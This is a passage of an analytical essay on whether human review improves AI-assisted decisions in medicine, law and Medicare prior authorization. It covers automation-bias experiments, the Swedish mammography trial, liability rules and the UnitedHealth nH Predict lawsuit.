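Courts have an advantage over medicine because lawyers are regularly paid to find the other side's mistakes, but this helps only when somebody contests the case. Most civil cases settle and most criminal defendants plead guilty, as Loomis did, so nobody may ever test the tools that influenced the settlement or plea. Opponents also differ in skill. A large firm will check every citation in a brief, but a tenant without a lawyer may not know how to look one up.

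Much legal work has no opponent to catch mistakes. In the invoices that Remus and Levy studied, the largest firms spent more than twice as many hours advising clients as reviewing documents. If a chatbot invents a case in a memo telling a client that a contract is safe to sign, the client is unlikely to notice, much as a patient is unlikely to notice that a sepsis score has missed their illness.

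Opponents also look for errors one case at a time, and they have no reason to measure how often a tool is right. Charlotin's database records errors that came to a court's attention, but nobody knows how many filings involved AI, so we can't calculate an error rate from it. A hospital that audits a score on thousands of patients can measure how often the score is wrong, which no lawsuit would reveal. Law firms could do the same by adapting the test they use in discovery. A firm could draw 300 citations at random from its internal memos and have someone check them against the sources. If all 300 were accurate, the firm could be fairly confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the citations in its memos were wrong.

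## Does review by professionals improve decisions?

To determine whether professional review improves decisions, an institution has to compare the results of the professional alone, the tool alone, and the two together. Few institutions measure all three. A law firm that samples its finished memos, for example, can learn how often they contain false citations, but not whether the lawyers' checking improved them. Many laws nevertheless assume that a professional who reviews a tool's output will catch its mistakes.

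### The assumption behind 41 policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers from around the world. All of them call for human oversight, by which Green means a person's judgment at the moment a tool produces a particular output. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Another 14 emphasize that a person must be free to disagree with the tool, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement.

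Green thinks these policies have two flaws. The first is that people mostly can't do the job the policies give them. A ban on solely automated decisions is easy to satisfy, since a clerk who approves everything counts as human involvement. Letting people disagree with a tool only helps if they do so when it is wrong. None of the policy documents defines meaningful involvement, but they generally expect reviewers to have the authority to override the tool, to understand it, and to weigh other evidence. According to Green, judges already have that authority and often use it badly, explanations don't reliably help, and people still rely too much on the tools even after training.

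The second flaw is that promising review makes bad tools look safe. Green's main example is the *Loomis* case. The Wisconsin court had doubts about COMPAS but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them, and it upheld the sentence partly because the score had not affected it. Green points out that a score is useless if it never changes a decision, because it can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

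### Better than the person, worse than the tool

The broadest evidence on the first flaw comes from two reviews of experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. The same team's update, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and has almost no studies in common with the first review.

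Both reviews measure effects with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If results follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70 percent of people without it. A g of −0.35 means that the average combination of person and AI does better than only about 36 percent of the results from the stronger of the two working alone.

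People usually do better work with AI than without it, but the combination often does worse than the AI alone. The first comparison matters most to a doctor deciding whether to use a tool, while a legislature deciding whether to put a doctor in charge of the tool should consider the second, which supports Green. The 2024 review also found that combining people and AI helped when people alone were better than the AI alone and hurt when the AI was better.

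These averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital because results varied enormously between experiments. Only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the 2026 review came with a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents found the studies and extracted the numbers for that review, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each step. Vaccaro and colleagues found that workers recruited through online task sites benefited less from AI than other participants, which is a reason for caution about applying experiments on the general public to doctors and judges.

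### When the tool is wrong

Averages can hide what happens in the cases reviewers are there to catch. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, long before modern AI. It can cause errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because no alert appeared.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

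| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The tool was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, much more often than a tool in clinical use should be, and no patient depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

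The other experiment tested whether readers overlook cancers that the AI fails to mark. Ten breast-screening readers in England's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. Requiring radiologists to double-check every prompt would not help with this problem, because the AI gave no prompt for these cancers.

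A common proposal is to show reviewers why a tool gave its answer. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 trial with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73 percent of the time without AI. A reasonably good model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 points with explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. The researchers also built deliberately biased models, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations for the biased models highlighted areas unrelated to the disease, but most clinicians still didn't see the problem.

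Without explanations, the loss from bad advice was about four times the gain from good advice. By this rough estimate, doctors would do better without a tool that behaved like the biased models in more than about a fifth of cases (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) = 20 percent).

Other evidence on explanations is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with AI, and the further rise to 88.5 percent when an explanation was added was not significant. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains in experiments where the AI's output came with an explanation, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. Explanations may help people use good advice, but there is much less reason to think they protect people from bad advice.

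Training doesn't seem to be enough either. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given language-model advice with serious errors planted in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those given the unaltered advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm. But it suggests that hospitals can't meet the EU's requirement on automation bias just by making staff aware of the bias.

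Some of this is ordinary deference. In another experiment in the same review, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. A hospital that asks a second doctor to check the first would therefore face some of the same difficulty, unless the second doctor gave an opinion before seeing the first doctor's.

### Good and bad overrides

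The best counterexample to Green comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which reports to investigate with help from a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. A technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

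The study observed experienced staff doing their real work, so it deserves more weight than an online experiment. But the staff had an advantage over the radiologists, because the fault was in the input data and they could look at the family's records and hear the caller's account for themselves. They might not have noticed a fault in the training data that affected every family of a certain kind. The study also does not show that their final decisions were better than correct scores would have been.

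Judges have a poor record of reviewing algorithmic recommendations. Green cites studies from several American jurisdictions in which judges frequently detained defendants before trial despite recommendations to release them. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. This added to any bias already in the score, so introducing the scores widened racial disparities in detention.

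An override can make predictions less accurate without being a mistake. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores at sentencing. The judges were systematically lenient to young defendants, whom the tool rated as high risk. They did badly as forecasters, but forecasting was only part of their job. Courts have long treated youth as a reason to blame someone less, and the tool wasn't designed to measure blame.

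That defense doesn't justify treating Black defendants more harshly than others with the same scores. But a single override usually isn't enough to tell whether the reason was mercy, prejudice or a fact missing from the record. A court would have to compare many overrides by race, age and stated reason.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence that professionals and tools can work well together comes from a Swedish breast screening trial that randomized about 106,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Normally two radiologists read each woman's images. In the AI group, software sent high-risk images to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also gave the radiologists decision support (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

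| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent. Unlike the laboratory experiments, the trial tested entire workflows on real patients, so its results include the effects of any automation bias the radiologists had.

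The increase in sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean that patients benefited. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all the cancers found at or between screenings. With AI, that is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or about 80 percent. But the total number of cancers found was 7.95 per 1,000 with AI and 6.76 without it, even though random assignment should have made the two groups about equally likely to have cancer. The extra cancers are probably a mixture of ones that later screening would have found and ones that would never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, but only finding dangerous cancers early helps patients. Cancers between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, which may have been due to chance, and the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

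The trial is also weaker evidence for human review than it appears, because it had no group in which AI worked alone. It compared two radiologists with a mixture of AI and one or two radiologists, so it shows that hospitals could replace some human reading with software. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did test AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, while AI alone found 0.98 times as many. The uncertainty ranges overlap (1.00 to 1.09 and 0.93 to 1.04), so the benefit of the remaining radiologist could be anywhere from zero to quite large. Even "AI alone" involved some human judgment, because the images it flagged went to a conference of radiologists.

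Results from ordinary practice agree with the trial's. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled women for more tests at about the same rate. The study didn't assign women at random, so its figures are less certain than the trial's.

### Doctors with language models

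Mammography suits human review because software can mark a suspicious spot and a radiologist can look at it. A language model's diagnosis is harder to check because a doctor has to redo much of the reasoning.

In an early trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. According to Sánchez, the median score was 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers suggested that the physicians may have asked poor questions, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted them, but they didn't test these explanations.

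Goh's group got a better result in a 2025 trial on managing patients' care, where there is often no single right answer. Among 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with conventional resources. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the trial did not clearly show that adding a doctor improved on the tool's own performance.

These trials used models that are now old, and the gap between doctors and models has probably grown. They also made the task easier for the model by giving it a written case with the relevant facts already collected. In a clinic, someone has to notice that a patient is limping or ask about medicines the patient forgot to mention. The "AI alone" scores on written cases therefore partly reflect the work of whoever wrote the cases.

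Another approach is to have the tool review the clinician. The clinic network Penda Health and OpenAI tested this in a 2025 study of 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. A language model read clinicians' notes during the visit and warned them about possible mistakes. In a sample of visits rated by independent doctors, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and fewer rated errors don't necessarily mean healthier patients. Still, this approach avoids some of the problems above, because the clinician has to think about the patient before seeing the model's opinion.

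### What can a reviewer add to a better tool?

Suppose a tool answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share A of cases. A reviewer changes a share c of its wrong answers and a share w of its right ones. Together they are right in this share of cases:

combined accuracy = A × (1 − w) + (1 − A) × c

Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than he or she introduces. This requires c ÷ w to be greater than A ÷ (1 − A), where A is the tool's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w is the share of its right answers that the reviewer wrongly changes. The table shows 1,000 cases in which c is 50 percent and w is 5 percent.

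| Tool's accuracy alone | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | 86.0% |
| 92% | 40 | 46 | 91.4% |
| 98% | 10 | 49 | 94.1% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in each row, but goes from helping to doing harm as the tool improves. To improve decisions made with the best tool, the reviewer would have to be more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Few people could do that using the same evidence as the tool. Green similarly argues that institutions adopt tools because they predict better than people, then ask the same people to find the tools' mistakes.

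The severity of errors matters as well as their number. In the second row, the reviewer fixes 40 errors and makes 46 new ones. If the 40 are missed cancers and the 46 are unnecessary scans, most patients would want the review. A profession can set this balance by letting reviewers add care on their own authority but requiring a second opinion before they remove care the tool recommended.

Reviewers can also improve on a tool that outperforms them if they have information it lacks, as the hotline staff in Pennsylvania did. For example, a doctor might know that a patient can't afford the recommended drug. This kind of review is most useful when the institution asks reviewers directly for the missing information instead of asking whether the score looks right.

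Another option is to review fewer cases. The Swedish trial concentrated radiologists' time on high-risk images, and Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. In some work, a specialist may not need to read each case. Sánchez describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software looked for eye disease without a specialist checking its answers at the clinic. The software had 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity, which met the targets set in advance for the US Food and Drug Administration.

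### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer's value depends on being able to do the work without the tool, and regular use of the tool may weaken that ability. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes Budzyń and colleagues' study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI detection. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before its introduction, and in 22.4 percent of those they did without AI in the three months after.

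The researchers didn't assign procedures at random, so changes in the patients or the season may have affected the results. The doctors may also have just been less careful when they knew the software was off, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study doesn't prove that AI makes doctors worse, but it is a reason to measure the problem elsewhere.

The tool could still be worth using even if doctors do lose skill. In a separate randomized trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. That gain is larger than the loss in the Polish study, so patients might still benefit overall if the software is nearly always on. But the loss matters when the software fails or when a hospital relies on the doctor to notice what the software missed. A hospital could have doctors do some procedures without AI and track the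 results, which would keep them in practice and show whether their skills were declining. Sánchez proposes evaluating such audits as a safety measure.

### What the Texas figures mean

WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to help review treatment requests, tests professional review on a much larger scale. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have needed the program's approval in advance for certain services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud. According to Medicare's published rules, quoted in The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), licensed clinicians determine all recommendations for non-payment.

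In Texas, approvals rose from 62 to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed the requests, according to newspaper reports in March. The figures also appear in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), from the lawsuit through which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, later obtained records about the pilot. Nonalgorithmic interprets the increase as clinicians reversing more than half of what the AI did not approve.

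But that isn't an error rate if the tool may only approve requests or refer them to a clinician. Referring a request that the clinician then approves isn't an error, just as a general practitioner isn't wrong to refer a patient who turns out to be healthy. The table compares Texas with two hypothetical tools. In each case, clinicians would refuse 16 of the 100 requests if they saw them all.

| Tool | Approves at once | Passes to clinicians | Clinicians approve | "Reversal rate" |
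|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, as reported | 62 | 38 | 22 | 58% |
| More cautious | 20 | 80 | 64 | 80% |
| Careless | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The cautious tool has the highest reversal rate. It doesn't change any outcome, but it makes more work for clinicians and delays more patients. The careless tool has a perfect reversal rate because clinicians never see the 11 requests it approves that they would have refused.

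Some of the 22 approvals may not involve a disagreement between the clinician and the tool. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* describes the 62 percent as approvals "on the first submission." The chief medical officer of Cohere Health, which handles Texas, expected approval rates to rise as doctors learned which documents to send. If a doctor added a missing scan after the first submission, the clinician and the tool were judging different evidence.

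If the software shows the clinician a recommendation to refuse, however, the 22 approvals would be real overrides. The 16 refusals would deserve more suspicion, because automation bias could have led clinicians to accept some bad recommendations. Medicare could investigate this by giving a random sample of requests to independent clinicians who can't see the tool's output. The sample should include requests that the tool approved at once.

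The reviewers' employers can receive up to 20 percent of the savings from refusals, according to the complaint. Some payment terms counter this incentive, including lower pay for poor quality and no payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. According to The Dispute Index, the Electronic Frontier Foundation questions whether the reviewers have enough time and authority to override the software.

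Records from Medicare's AI experiment give some reason for concern. EFF reported in September that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health, had refused more than it approved. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced more than 800 further pages in October. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) reports that they include a March letter to Virtix in which Medicare mentioned "denial patterns that raise questions." The rules required a clinician to review every refusal, but this didn't prevent the pattern. Medicare acted after providers complained, and because it could look across many cases.

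Many of the other problems in the letters were administrative, such as 459 requests in New Jersey still waiting for a decision letter. Hanson notes that the letters don't establish that anyone lost medically necessary care. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, however, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have in about two weeks. Such delays can harm patients even when the decision after review is correct.

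### Reviewing a case or testing the arrangement

Reviewing single cases can catch errors such as a mistyped blood pressure, but detecting a bias like the one in the care-management score takes an audit. Most hospital audits test only the tool, so they can confirm that a sepsis score is accurate but not whether doctors follow its mistakes or ignore its correct warnings.

Green proposes "institutional oversight," which would close that gap for government tools. An agency would have to justify using a tool for important decisions before adopting it. Some uses would be off limits no matter how accurate the tool was. For the rest, whether the use was justified would depend on how far people can trust the tool and how much the decision requires individual discretion.

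| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy tool** | People decide, using the tool only where research shows a benefit | People decide without the tool |
| **More trustworthy tool** | The tool mostly or entirely decides | People decide, using the tool only where research shows a benefit |

If an agency wanted people to oversee a tool, it would need evidence that they could. Green suggests laboratory tests with members of the public, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring of overrides after launch. The agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Green models this requirement on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

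The Swedish trial fits this proposal well because it compared two complete ways of working without anyone having to assume that either was better. A hospital could run a small version by showing a score for a random half of patients, hiding it for the rest and comparing the decisions. It would have to avoid hiding any score that staff already depend on for safety.

One objection is that Green judges human review too narrowly. In their 2023 article *Humans in the Loop*, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that people in automated systems have several roles besides correcting errors, including giving reasons, protecting dignity and keeping the system working when the software fails. A patient may reasonably want a doctor to explain a refusal even if the doctor never overturns one. This is a good reason to involve a person, but it doesn't justify telling patients that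 the person makes the decision more accurate.

Another objection is that demanding evidence first can also lead to deaths. Where people and tools might work together, Green would have people decide alone until research shows a benefit. In Sweden, that would have meant going without AI while the trial ran, which seems reasonable. It would be harder to justify a new trial whenever a developer updates its software. An institution could run a full trial of the original arrangement, then use smaller tests to check that each update hasn't made it worse. Green's preliminary tests on the public may also be misleading, given the evidence that online workers benefit less from AI.

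Public approval is the weakest part of the plan for most hospitals, which don't answer to a city council. Green suggests that federal agencies could use a process like notice and comment, in which they publish a proposal and respond to the public's views. But that process doesn't let the public block a proposal. The health department is removing the source attributes even though most comments opposed it. A hospital committee of doctors, nurses and patients would be less democratic than Green wants. But if it could block a tool until someone showed that staff made better decisions with it, it would have more power than the people who wrote those comments.

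## Who has the authority, and who is liable when a tool causes harm?

A hospital committee that can block a decision tool has a lot of power over patients' safety. But if it approves a bad tool and the tool injures a patient, the patient's lawyer will probably start with the treating doctor, who may have had no say in the purchase.

### Following a purchase

When a hospital buys a sepsis alert from the company that already supplies its record software, different people usually make the main decisions, though arrangements vary.

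| Decision | Who usually makes it | What a ward doctor who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the tool | Executives, often with advice from a committee | Object to the committee, if the hospital has one |
| Setting the threshold and choosing who gets alerts | A committee or department head, with IT staff making the change | Ask for a different setting and bring examples |
| Responding to one alert | The nurse or doctor on duty | Overrule it and record the reason |
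| Switching the tool off | A committee or senior executive | Report failures and ask for a review |

The doctor has real authority only in the third row. For *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulizio, Dua and colleagues held focus groups in mid-2025 with 19 people who work with AI at the Texas Medical Center in Houston. One clinician could not think of a way to turn some of the models off, and wondered whether a patient who objected to AI would have to find another doctor.

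Nurses can have even less freedom to overrule a tool. In 2023 the Wall Street Journal described an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center who was sure that a sepsis alert about her leukemia patient was wrong. She could override it with a doctor's approval, but said she would face discipline if she was mistaken. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required.

A junior lawyer who distrusts a firm's document-sorting software is in a similar position. The American Bar Association's model rules hold junior lawyers to their own ethical duties even when they act on a supervisor's orders, but protect those who follow a supervisor's reasonable answer to an arguable question. A junior could therefore rely on a partner's reasonable judgment that finding 91 percent of the relevant documents is good enough for a case, but a partner's instruction would be no defense for filing a citation the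 junior knows is false.

### How malpractice law treats a tool's advice

To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient generally has to prove that the doctor's care fell below the professional standard and that this caused an injury. Courts have traditionally based the standard largely on what competent doctors customarily do. In a 2019 JAMA article, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen examined how this applies to a doctor who receives advice from AI. The table simplifies their analysis.

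| The tool recommends | The doctor | Result for the patient | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care, correctly | Rejects it | Injury | Yes |
| Standard care, wrongly | Follows it | Injury | No |
| Unusual care, correctly | Rejects it | Injury | No |
| Unusual care, wrongly | Follows it | Injury | Yes |

A doctor who gives standard care is fairly safe from liability whatever the tool recommends. The legally safest way to use a tool is therefore to confirm what the doctor would have done anyway. This protects patients from strange advice, but it also discourages doctors from following a tool when it detects something they missed.

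In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many judges, approved a restatement of malpractice law that defines the standard of care as reasonable care and gives less weight to what doctors customarily do. In states that adopt it, a patient could more easily argue that a competent doctor would have used an accurate tool, or would have ignored a poor one that everyone else was using.

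Jurors may not reason as the table suggests. In a 2021 experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues, 2,000 American adults judged a doctor's treatment decision. Accepting a tool's advice to give standard care made the doctor seem more reasonable, but rejecting its advice to give unusual care had no similar effect.

A 2025 experiment in NEJM AI by Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how mock jurors judge a radiologist who misses something on a scan. When the radiologist missed a brain bleed without using AI, about 56 percent of jurors sided with the patient. The figure was 50 percent if AI had also missed the bleed, and 73 percent if AI had flagged it and the radiologist had disagreed. Telling jurors how often the tool raised false alarms lowered that 73 percent to about 49 percent.

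These were short written cases, and real jurors hear experts from both sides. But the result is still worrying for anyone who works with a tool that often raises false alarms. Most alerts from Epic's original sepsis model at Michigan were false, so doctors were right to doubt them. Each time they dismissed a true alert, though, the software would have kept a record that a patient's lawyer could show to a jury. A hospital that knows its tool's false alarm rate can help its doctors by keeping a record of that rate too.

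### Suing the hospital or the developer

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the doctors and nurses it employs. Patients can also sue it for its own mistakes, such as choosing an unsuitable tool, failing to train staff or ignoring signs that the software had stopped working. One of the Houston clinicians said that if a hospital installs a model and forgets about it, and the model breaks six months later and doctors start prescribing the wrong thing, the hospital is also accountable.

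Courts have decided few cases about harm involving AI tools. For a 2024 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Michelle Mello and Neel Guha looked for American court decisions about physical injuries involving software. They found 51, most of which involved conventional software. Much of the advice lawyers now give hospitals about AI is therefore an educated guess.

A developer can be liable for selling a defective product or for failing to warn about its dangers, but these claims are difficult to win. Courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a developer can often meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor instead of the patient. To prove a defective design, the patient usually has to show that a safer one was feasible, which requires expensive experts and access to the model. Federal law also blocks many injury claims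 over devices that went through the Food and Drug Administration's full approval process, but most AI devices took a quicker route that generally leaves such claims open.

Two recent cases outside medicine suggest that developers are becoming easier to sue. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her son used a chatbot and died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that the app was a product for the purposes of her claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates. A California judge held in 2024 that a developer could be liable as the agent of the employers who use its software, and in May 2025 let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide. These rulings don't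 bind a court in a malpractice case, but a patient's lawyer could use the same reasoning.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software. A court can presume that a product is defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that a defect is likely.

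Contracts can shift the cost after a court has divided the blame. Suppose a jury awards a patient $2 million and assigns 50 percent of the fault to the developer, 30 percent to the hospital and 20 percent to a doctor it employs. Without a contract that changes this split, the developer pays $1 million and the hospital pays the rest. If the hospital has agreed to reimburse the developer for claims arising from the tool's use, the hospital pays all $2 million. Ross Koppel and David Kreda complained in JAMA in 2009 that vendors of medical record software were using such terms, on the theory that clinicians should catch the software's errors.

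Mello and Guha advise hospitals to negotiate these clauses, just as they negotiate for disclosure. For buyers with little leverage, the concern is that practices will be left to assess AI tools by themselves and also carry the liability, Maya Sandalow of the Bipartisan Policy Center said in DHI's *What does the tug of war between AI innovation and regulation mean* (2026).

### The moral crumple zone

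Practitioners in this position may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls "moral crumple zones." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes accidents in which the blame fell on a person who had limited control over an automated system. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In these accidents, the person closest to the system took the blame, which protected the technology's reputation.

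One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice at flying manually at high altitude suddenly had to do so with unreliable readings. In both cases the operators made serious mistakes. Elish argues that public accounts concentrated on those mistakes and paid less attention to the designs that had made them likely.

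A doctor who reviews a tool's output can be in a similar situation. In the mammogram experiment, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. David Toro-Tobon, a Mayo Clinic physician, told DHI that doctors are being asked to act as a "safety valve" although most have not been trained to interpret AI outputs. He thinks developers and health systems should share accountability.

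Ulizio and colleagues report that some of the Houston participants disagreed, arguing that doctors are less likely to catch mistakes if someone else is held responsible, and that patients need to know who is responsible for their care. They are partly right, since a doctor who ignores an obvious error, such as a dose ten times too high, should not be able to blame the software. But liability can only make people more careful about errors they can see. Holding a doctor liable for a fault in the training data would do little to protect the next patient, while holding the hospital or developer liable might get the fault fixed.

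It is also unclear how often practitioners take the blame. There have been so few cases about AI that the crumple zone in medicine is still mostly a prediction. Many doctors have employers or insurers who pay the damages, so the doctors may not bear the financial loss themselves. The damage to a career is harder to pass on, because American insurers must report malpractice payments made on behalf of a named doctor to a national database that hospitals check before hiring.

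### Did UnitedHealth pressure staff to follow nH Predict?

A lawsuit in Minnesota may show what happens when an employer controls both the tool and the people reviewing it. The case involves UnitedHealth, the largest company in Medicare Advantage, through which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the tool nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving the hospital.

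Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set targets to keep stays within 1 percent of the length the tool predicted, and that it disciplined and fired employees who deviated. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that margin is less than five hours. The allegation about targets draws on an investigation by STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents showed managers setting this goal. No court has yet found that the company did these things.

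UnitedHealth Group gives a very different account in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). About 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physical therapists and other licensed staff) can approve care but cannot deny it. If they can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, they refer the case to one of about 122 physicians called medical directors. Only these physicians deny coverage, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. It has offered documents to show that their pay does not depend on how many requests they deny.

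Both accounts could be partly true. The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing a patient's case. At each review, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a physician who can end it. If managers pressed coordinators to meet the predicted dates, physicians would see more cases earlier and would probably issue more denials, even if they never looked at the tool's output.

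The magistrate judge rejected UnitedHealth's argument that records about the coordinators were irrelevant because coordinators can't deny care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on March 9, requires the company to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators and medical directors. The company must also produce its internal AI Review Board's documents about the tool, but not the tool's data, rules or source code, which matter less to this dispute than the instructions to staff.

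The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the tool was the cause, because the company brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures at the same time as the software.

The 90 percent error rate that many reports give for the tool is misleading. According to the complaint, the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so these figures don't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong. Reversals are also common throughout Medicare Advantage. Potter, a critic of the insurance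 industry, notes that in 2023 patients and doctors appealed about 12 percent of all the program's advance denials and won more than 80 percent of those appeals.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He left two claims based on the insurance contract, in which the company promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore consider whether the company kept that promise, not whether each patient needed more care. UnitedHealth might win by proving that a physician made every denial, unless the plaintiffs show that the physician's role was a formality.

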